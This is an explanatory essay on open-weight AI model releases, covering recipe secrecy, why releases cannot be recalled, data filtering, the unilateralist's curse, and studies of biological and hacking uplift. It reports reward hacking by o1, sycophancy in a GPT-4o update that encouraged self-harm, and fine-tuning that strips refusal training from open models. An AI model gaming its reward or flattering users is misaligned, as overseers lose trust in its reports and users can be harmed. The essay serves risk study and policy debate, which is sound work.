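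In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach and colleagues disputed the usual interpretation of these gains. Earlier work implied that efficiency rose about 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues tested individual improvements on small models and added estimates from other studies, but could explain less than a 100-fold gain. Most of the rest seemed to come from improvements that help more as models get larger, especially the switch to the transformer, the design behind today's language models. If Gundlach and colleagues are right, published methods have helped large laboratories far more than small ones, and a small group would have to wait longer than the average rate suggests.

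Developers' own claims are a weak guide to what others can do with a published recipe. The efficiency gain that Moonshot AI estimated for Kimi K3 applies to a company training a very large model, and somebody with eight chips might gain much less.

### Who keeps recipes secret, and why

The best-known laboratories used to publish their methods, but several now disclose much less. OpenAI withheld GPT-4's size, data, hardware and training method from its 2023 technical report, citing competition and safety. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind was holding back generative AI papers for six months if it considered them strategically important.

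In 2018, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a California nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, adopted a stricter policy, though it had no product to protect. It kept new research private by default and published a result only if it saw a good reason to. It worried about speeding up AI in general, and also wanted its researchers to be able to follow an idea without first asking whether it was safe to share. Some physicists had kept fission results to themselves for similar reasons before the wartime bomb projects. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, discuss how a government could classify AI research.

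By contrast, the Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit in Seattle, has since 2024 released its OLMo models with their weights, training data, code and copies of the models saved during training. It does this so that outsiders can study how an ability develops and which texts it might have come from.

A company may withhold a paper to prevent misuse or to protect its commercial lead, and these motives are easy to confuse, but its other decisions should help distinguish them. A company that is worried about misuse has no reason to hide a better way of making models refuse dangerous requests, and should be willing to show its methods to vetted outsiders. If it is protecting its lead, it has reason to hide anything a rival could use, however harmless, and can be more open once rivals have caught up. A six-month delay fits the commercial motive better, since a method that helps people build dangerous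 models doesn't become safe after six months, although a short delay could give defenders time to prepare.

OpenAI hid o1's raw reasoning from users for both safety and commercial reasons. It wanted to read the reasoning for signs that the model was trying to manipulate users. That meant not training the model on what it ought to say there, and OpenAI didn't want to show users the unfiltered result. But it also listed "competitive advantage" among its reasons. The software developer Simon Willison, in *Notes on OpenAI’s new o1 chain-of-thought models*, took this to mean that OpenAI wanted to stop rivals from training on the reasoning, and he was unhappy about the loss of transparency. The safety reason is a decent argument for hiding the reasoning from the public, but not from independent researchers.

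The experience with R1 suggests that the commercial worry was justified. R1 displayed its reasoning, and within months other groups had used it to train their own models. A closed service can ban customers who do this, but only if it detects them. *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*, a proposal for more American open-weight releases from the Manhattan Institute, a think tank, reports that Chinese laboratories have used fraudulent accounts to distil American models. It also reports that the White House science adviser Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot AI of building Kimi K3 by distilling Anthropic's Fable, and that American security agencies warned of "industrial-scale" distillation in September 2026. These accusations come from one side of a commercial and political rivalry, and a few public statements can't establish how much distilling Fable contributed to Kimi K3. But if distillation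 works anywhere near as well on the largest models as it did on small ones, a company that sells access to its model can't stop others from reproducing the model's abilities just by keeping the recipe secret.

### What secrecy does to safety research

Critics of secrecy reply that a recipe contains safety information too. OpenAI said that it couldn't train o1's working to comply with its policies, because the working would then stop being a reliable sign of what the model was doing. Outsiders can't verify that OpenAI refrained from this training. DeepSeek disclosed in its paper that the harmlessness reward for R1 covered the model's working as well as its final answers. Without the published recipe, readers who accept OpenAI's reasoning wouldn't know that R1's working may be an unreliable sign of what the model is doing.

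Outside review also improved what DeepSeek disclosed. The training cost first appeared in the supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), the peer-reviewed version published in Nature eight months after the release. Anyone who hosts the model needs to know that, in DeepSeek's own tests, R1 gave unsafe responses to 85.9% of prompts designed to defeat its safeguards, and to 4.3% when an external filter was running.

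Defenders of secrecy can answer that a company could publish findings like these without the recipe. OpenAI partly did this with o1, reporting scores on several safety tests and mentioning that the model had found ways to cheat its reward. This compromise is reasonable for test results, because outsiders can partly repeat the tests through the paid service. It works much less well for claims about how the company trained the model, which nobody outside can check.

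The Manhattan Institute proposes giving American laboratories the antitrust exemption they want so that they can cooperate against theft and distillation. In return, they would have to release capable open-weight models on a regular schedule, after independent risk evaluations. Researchers would have more models to study but wouldn't necessarily learn how the laboratories trained them. Mark and Scher want some research withheld until the government clears it, since algorithmic advances could help people build dangerous systems even if nobody releases any weights.

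The case for keeping a recipe secret is strongest when publishing it would save a well-equipped rival a lot of time and reveal little about safety. That case is weak for most of what DeepSeek published about R1. The general approach was already known, a small group gained more from the model's answers than from the algorithm, and outsiders learned things about R1's safety from the paper that they couldn't have learned from the model's scores.

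## Can a release be undone?

A developer who is unsure whether a model is dangerous can sell it as a service and withdraw it if something goes wrong. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, which then ran ChatGPT, and outside evaluations found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that OpenAI released in August 2025. People were downloading it from Hugging Face more than 3 million times a month. OpenAI could publish a corrected version, but it could not replace or delete the copies on other people's machines.

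### What the developer gives up

Once people have the weights, the developer can't recall the model. It also can't filter or log their requests or cut anyone off, as it could with a service, and it usually doesn't know who they are. It can publish filters alongside the weights, but these are separate programs that nobody has to run.

Losing the logs matters even if nobody misuses the model. Casper and colleagues point out that researchers struggle to track how far an open-weight model has spread and how people use it, which makes it harder to weigh the costs and benefits of releasing it. Anyone judging the release a year later will have less evidence than they would for a closed model.

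The developer still has some influence. Its licence continues to apply, although it probably restrains a company with lawyers and a reputation much more than it restrains a criminal. *Beyond the Binary* notes that somebody allegedly used Meta's open-weight models for Chinese military purposes even though the licence prohibited it. The developer can also stop distributing the model. Most ordinary users won't hunt for an old file on an obscure website, though the people who would include the ones the developer is worried about.

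A release can also make models that the developer still controls less secure. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, people can study an open-weight model to find weaknesses in similar closed models. These weaknesses are harder to find by using the closed models alone.

### The LLaMA leak

On 24 February 2023, Meta offered LLaMA, a family of four language models with 7 billion to 65 billion weights, to researchers at universities, government agencies and nongovernmental organizations. Meta didn't mean to publish the weights, so researchers had to apply for access and agree to a licence that ruled out commercial use. A week later, according to *Runaway LLaMA*, somebody posted a link to the whole package on 4chan, an anonymous message board.

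The link used BitTorrent, a system in which people who download a file also pass pieces of it to others, so there was no central server to shut down. CyberScoop reported that someone filed a request on Meta's GitHub page, where the company shares its code, asking Meta to add the link. Others posted copies on GitHub and Hugging Face. Meta sent takedown requests on copyright grounds, and Vice found that at least one copy on GitHub had gone offline. The takedowns could remove the copies that were easiest to find, but they didn't affect those people had already downloaded.

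Other people then made the weights easier to use. On 10 March, the programmer Georgi Gerganov released llama.cpp, free software that could run the smaller LLaMA models on an ordinary laptop. The same month, researchers at Stanford fine-tuned the smallest model into a chatbot called Alpaca. They soon took down their public demonstration after it gave out misinformation, but they had already published their training examples and code, so anyone with the leaked weights could build something similar. Another university team published its derivative, Vicuna, as a list of differences from Meta's weights, which was useful only to people who already had LLaMA.

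In June, the US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, complaining that the model was now "available to anyone, anywhere in the world, without monitoring or oversight", according to the Office of Senator Josh Hawley's *Hawley and Blumenthal Demand Answers from Meta* (2023). They feared fraud, malware and harassment, but the abuses they could point to were milder. Hey SoCal reported that one was the use of LLaMA to write Tinder profiles and automate the conversations that followed. The leak is good evidence that nobody can recall weights, but it does little to show that such a release causes much damage. Meta seems not to have been too alarmed, since it offered the next version, Llama 2, for public download that July.

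LLaMA was also an attempt at managed access. Vetting recipients doesn't make a release reversible if each of them gets the file, because one careless or disobedient recipient can make it public.

### Why refusal training doesn't bind someone who has the weights

Refusal training works reasonably well against people who can only type questions, but someone with the weights can remove the refusals and get at the knowledge behind them. This is because the training mostly changes how a model responds rather than removing that knowledge. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes an earlier study that called the result of such fine-tuning a "wrapper" over abilities that are still there.

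A user doesn't need the skill to remove a model's safeguards, because other people have already disabled them in thousands of open-weight text models and shared the altered models. Users can also weaken safeguards by accident. *Beyond the Binary* describes research in which users weakened a model's safety training while fine-tuning it for a harmless purpose, and standard tests often failed to detect the change.

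Casper and colleagues conclude that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards. Developers can therefore only hope to make this expensive and tedious.

### Leaving the knowledge out

The most promising way to make a released model harder to misuse is to keep dangerous knowledge out of it from the start. *Deep Ignorance*, a paper from the nonprofit research group EleutherAI and the UK government's AI Security Institute, describes models that knew little about biological threats because their training data had been filtered. The first filter flagged documents containing at least two terms from a technical word list. A small language model, trained on examples labelled by experts, then classified the flagged documents as dangerous or safe. The strictest version skipped this second step and removed every flagged document, about 8% of those in the main stage of training.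 Filtering added less than 1% to the computing needed for training.

O'Brien and colleagues compared the filtered models with ordinary models treated after training to disrupt how they handled dangerous topics. Earlier safeguards of this kind had typically failed within several hundred steps of hostile fine-tuning. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps. Fine-tuning on unrelated text quickly undid the post-training safeguard but didn't restore the knowledge missing from the filtered models. Combining the two approaches worked best, though no combination withstood every test.

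This is a large improvement on a very low starting point. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 10,000 steps isn't much in absolute terms, since anyone equipped to run a hundred can run thousands more at little extra cost. They have more hope that suitable text will be hard to get. The fairly harmless dataset they used for hostile fine-tuning was part of a collection that cost over $200,000 to produce, and a dangerous one would require rarer expertise. As a precaution, they published their models but not the text they had filtered out.

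Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, have since estimated that someone with suitable data could reverse the safeguard in *Deep Ignorance* for less than $100 in computing, though they add that some people may lack the skill. Their own experiments used models trained on protein sequences. Biologists use such models to predict, for instance, how a mutation will affect a protein. Removing viral proteins from the training data made the models worse at viral proteins but left them about as good at the rest. Fine-tuning on the missing proteins restored the lost performance and cost at most about $80, even for the largest model, which has 3 billion weights. The sequences are in public databases, so the shortage of data that O'Brien and colleagues were counting on doesn't exist for these proteins.

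Two other studies tested ways to improve on filtering. Both used medical knowledge as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge, and both trained models with at most 1.8 billion weights. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual words and phrases instead of whole documents, which preserved more of the useful text around them. Their largest filtered model was so poor at medical text that an unfiltered model could match it with about one seven-thousandth of the computing power. When whole documents were removed, the figure was about one thirtieth. The effect grew with model size, which is encouraging because the models people worry about are much larger.

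But further training can quickly supply the knowledge that filtering kept out of a model. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) measured how much medical text it took to bring a filtered model with about a billion weights up to the level of an unfiltered one. Filtering by words and phrases only about doubled the amount that ordinary filtering required. Their own method combined filtering with interruptions every 50 training steps to push the model away from correctly predicting some of the removed documents. Undoing this took about 2.1 million tokens, compared with 100,000 after filtering alone. That is about twenty times as much, but still only about one ten-thousandth of the text used to train the model.

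The explanation for the original result is also disputed. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) argue in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* that the slower relearning seen in *Deep Ignorance* need not come from the missing information, though they limit this conclusion to the runs and computing budget they tested.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) still describes careful selection of training data as a state-of-the-art way to make open-weight models resist tampering. That seems fair, but mainly because the alternatives are weak. Such filtering probably stops a casual user and only delays a determined one. It also works much better against some dangers than others. A developer can remove virology papers and still have a good general model, but probably couldn't remove what a model needs to attack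 computer systems without also removing what it needs to defend them. Casper and colleagues list this as an open question, and report that one attempt at filtering, for gpt-oss, was ineffective.

### When is it worth waiting?

If nobody can undo a release, a developer should sometimes hold back a model that is probably safe. Suppose that a release is worth V if the model is safe and costs L if it's harmful, and that the probability of harm is p. The developer can release now, or wait one period and find out which kind of model it has. Waiting costs b in lost benefits if the model turns out to be safe. If it turns out to be harmful, the developer never releases it. The average results are:

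*release now: (1 − p)V − pL*

*wait: (1 − p)(V − b)*

Waiting is better when *pL* is greater than *(1 − p)b*. *V* drops out because a safe model gets released either way, assuming it's worth more than the cost of the delay.

Here is an illustration with invented numbers, in which p is 0.02, V is 100, L is 1,000 and b is 10.

| | Safe (98%) | Harmful (2%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release now | 100 | −1,000 | 78 |
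| Wait one period | 90 | 0 | 88.2 |

The expected benefits of releasing now exceed the expected harms, so a developer who compared only those two would release. But waiting is even better, because it avoids an expected loss of 20 and gives up an expected 9.8.

This depends heavily on the release being irreversible. Suppose the developer could withdraw a harmful model after one period, when it had done 100 units of damage instead of 1,000. The expected loss from releasing now would be 2, less than the 9.8 lost by waiting. A developer with these doubts could therefore reasonably sell the model as a service today and keep the weights private for now.

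The calculation favors waiting in one respect, because it assumes that the developer will learn whether the model is harmful. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, quotes the machine-learning professor David Krueger, who told the Canadian House of Commons that existing tests can show that a system is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe". If tests would catch a harmful model only some of the time, waiting prevents only that share of the expected loss. In the illustration, tests would have to catch a harmful model at least 49% of the time to justify the delay. A developer could learn more by first offering the model as a service, but people may do things with downloaded weights that they couldn't do through the service.

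Waiting also achieves less if a rival releases an equivalent model in the meantime, because the harm then happens anyway. If this happens with probability *s*, the expected loss that waiting prevents falls to *(1 − s)pL*. With the numbers above, waiting stops being worthwhile once *s* passes about 0.51.

That threshold treats b as fixed, which makes sense if b is mostly the developer's own lost business. If b is mostly a loss to the public, the rival's release makes up for much of that too, and the case for waiting holds at higher values of s. "Someone else will release it anyway" may therefore be a sound argument for the company's own interests even when waiting would be better for everyone else.

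### The unilateralist's curse

Even careful, unselfish rivals can release something harmful. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016), Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg considered a group of people who all want what is best for everyone, any one of whom can take some action that affects them all. Each forms an honest but imperfect estimate of whether the action would do good. If it would do harm, most of them will probably see this, but the action will still be taken if one of them doesn't. The most optimistic person in effect decides for everyone, and is likely to be more mistaken the larger the group is.

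One of their examples is Thomas Austin, a landowner who imported a dozen or two rabbits to Australia in 1859. Many other people could have done this and hadn't. Austin thought a few rabbits could do little harm, but they multiplied into one of the country's most hated pests.

If each of N developers independently has a probability e of wrongly releasing a harmful model, the probability that at least one of them does so is:

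*1 − (1 − e)ᴺ*

If ten developers each independently have a 5% chance of mistakenly releasing a harmful model, the chance that at least one of them releases it is about 40%, even though all ten may be careful by ordinary standards. Bostrom and colleagues noted that the problem also arises with reversible actions, but in a milder form, because someone can undo them.

Real developers read the same research and watch one another's releases, so they will often be right or wrong together, which lowers the figure. If all ten always made the same judgement, it would be 5%. But real developers aren't purely altruistic, and a company that profits from a release has a reason to be optimistic about the risks.

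The curse also affects the decision to wait, because each developer has a better excuse for not being careful as the number of developers grows. A developer with nine such rivals faces a 37% chance that at least one of them will release an equivalent harmful model, so in the earlier illustration it should still wait. With fourteen rivals the chance is just over 51%, and the developer should no longer wait.

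Bostrom and colleagues recommended a "principle of conformity", under which people in this position become less willing to act alone. They can share their evidence and reasoning, although sharing an information hazard may itself be dangerous. They can also go along with a group decision even if they disagree with it, or each correct for the possibility that their own estimate is too optimistic. In one version of the model, a person who is the only one able to act should go ahead whenever the estimated value is above zero, but if four people are able to act, each should require an estimate at least as large as a typical error.

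The principle doesn't require giving everyone a veto, which would block too many good models. If any one of ten reviewers can block a release, and each independently wrongly blocks 5% of good models, about 40% of good models will be blocked. The principle is hard to apply when developers are competitors in different countries and some think the others are exaggerating the danger to protect their sales.

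### What becomes less serious with time

The weights stay public, but the harm they can do may shrink. In 2023, the larger LLaMA models were good enough to attract attention from senators, and today hardly anyone would choose one for any purpose. Most released models will probably fall out of use in the same way. However, a model that can help someone make a pathogen can still do so after better models appear, and people may have improved it in the meantime with further training or new tools.

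Hardware also limits who can use a released model. Few criminals could run a model as large as Kimi K3 on their own machines, and a cloud company can refuse to host a model or cut off a customer, which restores some of the control the developer gave up. This works best in the first years after a release, because chips get cheaper and programmers find ways to run models on less hardware, as Gerganov did within two weeks of LLaMA's announcement.

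Defences improve too, but much faster in cybersecurity than in biology. Once software companies have fixed the flaws a model can find, the model is much less useful to attackers, except against the many machines that nobody updates. Vaccines and better ventilation take years. Delaying a release by a few months could therefore be quite valuable in cybersecurity, where defenders could use the time to repair their systems, but would achieve little in biology.

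All of these reduce L, so a developer who expects a model to age quickly or defences to improve soon has less reason to hold the model back. In the illustration, waiting stops being worthwhile once L falls below 490, about half its original value.

### Keeping the weights private

Keeping a model closed doesn't rule out an irreversible loss, because someone might steal it, and a stolen copy is no easier to recall than a published one. However, a government that steals a model has good reason to keep it to itself, so the model may never reach the lone criminals who are people's main worry about open weights. But an adversary with plenty of chips would then have the model, and the developer might not know.

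Central control also has lasting drawbacks. The power to withdraw a dangerous model also lets a company withdraw a useful one or raise its price, and a hospital that has built its systems around that model can do little about it. If the hospital had downloaded the weights, it could keep using the model. Casper and colleagues list wider research and decentralized power among the benefits of open weights. They say DeepSeek's release of R1 let independent researchers do safety work on a model close to the best available.

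Keeping weights private may have consequences that are harder to reverse than the decision itself. A developer can publish private weights at any time, which is a reason to be cautious and wait. But if a few companies become the only suppliers of a technology that governments and businesses depend on, publishing old weights five years later won't undo that.

Longer delays also lose more. In the illustration, one period of waiting loses 9.8 on average and prevents an expected loss of 20. If it takes three periods to find out whether the model is harmful, and each loses the same amount, waiting loses 29.4, which is more than the 20 it prevents, so the developer should release the model now.

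## How much does a release add to what people can already do?

A developer deciding whether to wait needs some idea of how much harm a release would add to what people could already do, which policy writers call its marginal risk. A common test is to ask the model a dangerous question and see whether it answers correctly. A correct answer shows very little about marginal risk if Wikipedia has the same answer or a rival's model gives it just as readily.

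### Six steps

In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues proposed a way to assess marginal risk, adapted from how computer-security specialists think about attackers. The table lists the six steps and the paper's answers for one threat, the use of AI to find flaws in software.

| Step | What to establish | Their answer in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Threat | Who would do what, and with what resources | Lone hackers, small groups or states look for flaws to exploit |
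| 2. Existing risk | How much of this happens without open models | Attackers already have automated tools for finding flaws |
| 3. Existing defences | What already limits the damage | Defenders run the same tools first, pay outsiders to report flaws, and use several layers of protection |
| 4. Evidence of marginal risk | What open models add | No known case of an attacker succeeding this way with an open model |
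| 5. Ease of defence | How defences could adapt | Defenders can use the models too, and know their own systems better |
| 6. Uncertainty and assumptions | What would change the answer | Defenders might lose their lead in tools, fail to invest in them, or face much better models |

Kapoor and colleagues concluded that the marginal risk was low. They followed the same steps for fake sexual images of real people and reached the opposite conclusion. People had made such images with Photoshop for years, but once someone fine-tunes an open image model to depict a particular person, others can produce them with hardly any skill. Many of these models run on a laptop or phone. There had already been victims, and Kapoor and colleagues thought defence would be hard.

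The result of the fourth step depends largely on what the release is compared with. A release may add a lot compared with a web search, less compared with a closed service, and almost nothing compared with an open model published last month. Kapoor and colleagues allowed for all these comparisons and warned against assuming that closed services are safe, since their safeguards can fail and a provider can't easily tell a criminal looking for software flaws from a security tester doing the same.

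They then checked seven earlier studies of misuse against the six steps and found the analysis incomplete in six. None of those six could show on its own that open models had made anything worse, though they weren't necessarily wrong. In biology, open models could give accurate information about pathogens that might cause a pandemic, but that information was also on the internet, and two experiments had found that access to a model didn't significantly help people get it. Researchers have since produced much better evidence on biology.

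### A trial in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest experiment so far, run in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in the summer of 2025. The 153 participants had little or no laboratory experience, and most were undergraduates. Researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. The models ran without the safety classifiers that companies use to block dangerous requests.

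The participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to attempt tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence. They worked with a virus that biologists use to carry genes into cells. Nobody taught them the techniques or gave them a protocol, and they had to pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones.

The main measure was how many people completed all three core tasks, which were growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with models completed all three (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). The difference could easily be due to chance.

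On other measures the models seemed to help. In the group with models, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% of the others, a difference that fell just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. The group with models also succeeded about six days sooner. When Hong and colleagues divided the tasks into 22 steps, the group with models had a higher completion rate on 21 of them.

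So few people finished that the trial was unlikely to detect a moderate effect on the main measure. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them. At the rates they saw, they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. They therefore pooled the results from all the tasks, and estimated that models made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62. They hadn't planned this analysis, so it deserves less weight.

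The trial is good evidence that models of that generation didn't make novices ten times more likely to succeed at such tasks, but it does little to rule out a smaller benefit. Hong and colleagues supplied the laboratory and materials, which somebody working in secret would have to obtain. They also warn that their results may not suit a worst-case estimate of what the best models can do.

### Tests on a screen

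Novices gained much more from models on tasks done at a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) compared novices with and without models on eight sets of biology problems, some with time limits of up to 13 hours. Ten people from backgrounds such as English and philosophy answered written questions, alternating between working with models and without them. Another 47, who had studied science or engineering and could program, typically did one longer task each.

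The paper describes novices with models as 4.16 times more accurate than those without, but this figure is a ratio of odds. Accuracy itself rose from about 5% to just over 17%, or between three and four times as high. On a virology troubleshooting test, novices scored 27.7% with models and 5.1% without, while experts scored 22.2%. Novices with models beat the experts on three of the four tests that both groups took, although the experts had no AI and only 15 to 30 minutes for each question.

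On one long virology task, novices with models did no better than those without (53.4% against 58.2%). Zhang and colleagues had given everyone the published paper describing the method, and they suspect this removed most of the models' advantage because nobody had to search for the paper. The task had other problems, including an instruction left out by accident, so the result is weak evidence. But it suggests that much of a model's value to a novice comes from finding the right source.

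### Why the results diverge

An expert who writes an exam question about a failed experiment uses the right terms and includes the relevant facts. A novice whose cells are dying may not know which facts are relevant, or notice when the model's advice is wrong. In the DNA task in Hong and colleagues' trial, models frequently suggested incorrect sequences and reagents. Participants with models submitted their first requests for materials sooner than those without, but were no more likely to request the right ones.

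Laboratory work also takes manual and visual skills that come with practice. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model, presumably because it is easier to copy someone handling cells under sterile conditions than to follow written instructions.

Some people may have used the models badly. Four in ten never uploaded an image to a model, and in Zhang and colleagues' study the models often scored higher alone than when a novice was using them. But the heavier users in the laboratory trial did no better at growing cells than the lighter users, so using a model more doesn't seem to be enough.

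A laboratory project also needs every stage to work, so help with one stage is harder to detect. Suppose that 55.3% of people can grow the cells, as in the group without models, that a fifth of those people can also assemble the DNA, and that three-fifths of that smaller group can make the virus. (The last two figures are invented.) About 6.6% would complete all three stages. If a model raises the first figure to 68.8% and changes nothing else, about 8.3% would. Among 77 people, the difference is about one extra success, which a trial of this size would almost certainly miss.

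The gap between models' performance on screen and their usefulness in the laboratory may shrink. The UK government's AI Security Institute reported in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 that models were increasingly able to support people in real time as they worked in a laboratory. Robots could also do some of the manual work. In *ABC-Bench*, Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues (2026) had an OpenAI model write instructions for a laboratory robot, while a person described the equipment and passed back error messages. The robot assembled DNA correctly in all three attempts, though this was a single routine step using a commercial kit.

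### What closed services already allow

Both experiments with novices compared people who could use AI models with people who couldn't. This is a sensible way to test whether AI adds to biological risk, but anyone about to publish weights needs to know what the weights add for people who can already use ChatGPT and Claude. If those services answered every dangerous question, an equally capable open model would add very little.

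In mid-2025, models with safeguards seem to have answered many questions. Zhang and colleagues report that 89.6% of the participants with models showed no sign of difficulty getting past the safeguards, although some of the questions came from ordinary science tests, which a model would be unlikely to refuse.

Some closed models have since become stricter. Liu and colleagues tested eight models on three tasks, one of which was to disguise DNA so that the companies selling it wouldn't recognize a dangerous order. Every model outperformed the median human expert on all three tasks. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 refused every request for help with the disguise, while the open-weight models Qwen3.5 and Kimi K2.5 rarely refused anything. Google's closed Gemini 3.1 Pro also rarely refused.

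The marginal risk of an open model depends partly on what other companies do. If every closed service became good at refusing dangerous requests, an existing open model of the same ability would add more risk than it does now.

### OpenAI's worst-case test

Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI compared it directly with other models. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) assumed an attacker who had technical skill, suitable training data and at least a million dollars' worth of computing, but couldn't have built such a model from scratch. They rewarded the larger gpt-oss model for complying with unsafe requests, which brought refusals close to zero with little loss of ability. They then trained one copy on biology problems, with access to the web, and another on hacking puzzles.

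The biology copy did slightly better than o3, a closed OpenAI model, on one of OpenAI's own tests and worse on the others. It could write good long answers about biological threats, but was worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols. In outside tests with SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, it did about as well as o3 on average and scored 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek's R1 with web browsing.

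The copy trained for hacking barely improved. Wallace and colleagues attribute this to general weaknesses, such as using time poorly and stopping too early, which more hacking training didn't fix. In simulated networks, every model they tested, including o3, failed completely unless it had hints.

Wallace and colleagues thought releasing gpt-oss might contribute "a small amount of net-new biorisk capabilities" but wouldn't significantly advance the frontier. Two other summaries are accurate but give only part of this finding. Zhang, in the thesis that quotes David Krueger, reports only that the release could add new biorisk capabilities, which makes it sound more alarming. In its model card, OpenAI emphasizes that another open-weight model already scored at or near gpt-oss's level on most of the biology tests, which makes the release sound safer.

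Wallace and colleagues also acknowledge a flaw in the comparison. They gave gpt-oss extra training to make it more dangerous but tested rival open models without it, because they couldn't afford to do the same for every model. This probably exaggerated how much gpt-oss added. But a better-equipped attacker might have got more out of gpt-oss than they did, and OpenAI was judging a product it wanted to release.

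### How far behind are open models?

If a closed model can do something no open model can, the next open release may add a good deal. Epoch AI, a research institute that combines many tests into one index of ability, found in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. Its earlier estimate was three months, and Raschka's comparison gave a similar range of two to six months.

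A lag of four months means that closed models reached the current level of open models four months ago. Closed models have improved since then, so the gap in capability can be larger than the lag suggests. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6 came out in April 2026 and scored 151.6 on Epoch AI's index, a little below the 153.5 of Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which was five months old. Three days later OpenAI released GPT-5.5, which scored 158.2. On average, open models trailed closed ones by 8 points, about the same as the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

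The lag also varies from one skill to another. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts it at about seven months on a test of reasoning about photographs of half-built IKEA furniture. For cybersecurity, the best source is AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026. AISI tested models on 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program, and on simulated attacks against whole networks. The best open model at the time, GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Z.ai, did about as well on the short tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older.

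The longest simulation that AISI describes has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. AISI therefore put the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. The simulated networks had no defenders trying to stop the attack, so the results are better evidence of how the models compare than of what they could do to a well-run company.

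Open models were also cheaper. A full attempt at a simulation cost about $85 with either Claude model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro, which didn't get as far. A low price might matter more to a criminal than a few months' progress, because it allows many more attempts.

### What Kimi K3 changed

Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 in July and, according to its own figures, the model was almost level with the best American models at command-line work. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, a newsletter article about the AI industry, that nobody had used DeepSeek's R1 for economically valuable work, but that K3 and Z.ai's GLM 5.3 could do many of the programming jobs that had made Anthropic rich.

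The results for hacking were different. The Decoder reported that AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, jointly tested how far K3 and other models could get towards exploiting 41 real flaws in the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs programs on web pages. K3 did better than GLM-5.2 and set a record for open-weight models, but it trailed the leading American models by a wide margin and couldn't complete the hardest stages. It did not refuse to help with attacks.

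So K3 made more ability available for anyone to download, but open models still trailed the best closed ones at hacking. The developer's scores on ordinary programming tests were a poor guide to how dangerous the model would be.

### A few months' warning

The lag between closed and open models gives defenders some warning. If a dangerous ability appears first in a closed model, the developer can limit who uses the model while software companies look for the flaws it can find. In April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 showed two of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen. If open models took four to seven months to catch up, they would match those two between August and November.

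AISI cautioned that its measurements couldn't predict this, because open developers might not be able to repeat such large jumps. But Andrew Strait, a senior AISI official, had warned in June that open models could soon have similar abilities, according to Figueiredo's *Cyber risks sharpen as open-source AI closes gap with frontier models* (2026).

The same few months also limit what a closed developer's safeguards can achieve. Once an open model matches Anthropic's best, someone Anthropic has banned can download the open one instead, so the safeguards would have delayed that person by about half a year.

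A lag can also make a release look safer than it is. A developer who publishes a model four months behind the frontier can always truthfully claim that closed models are more capable. This was part of OpenAI's case for gpt-oss, which it compared with o3. The comparison is reassuring when the best closed models are harmless, but if they are dangerous and their developers have to guard them closely, an open model just behind them may be dangerous too.

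### Many small steps

The main theoretical objection to judging releases by marginal risk is that each release raises the baseline. The next developer then has to show only that its model adds a little to what people can already do, and these small increases can add up unnoticed.

Epoch AI's index gives a rough illustration. Qwen3-235B, an open-weight model from July 2025, scored 145.8. DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 146.5 in December, Kimi K2.5 scored 148.2 in January and Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 in April. The largest of these steps was 3.4 points, and Epoch AI's range of uncertainty for each score is at least nine points wide. A developer comparing its model with the previous one could reasonably have called the difference noise each time. Over nine months the total was 5.8 points, or about 70% of the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. (The index measures general ability, not danger, but a test of dangerous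 abilities could creep upwards in the same way.)

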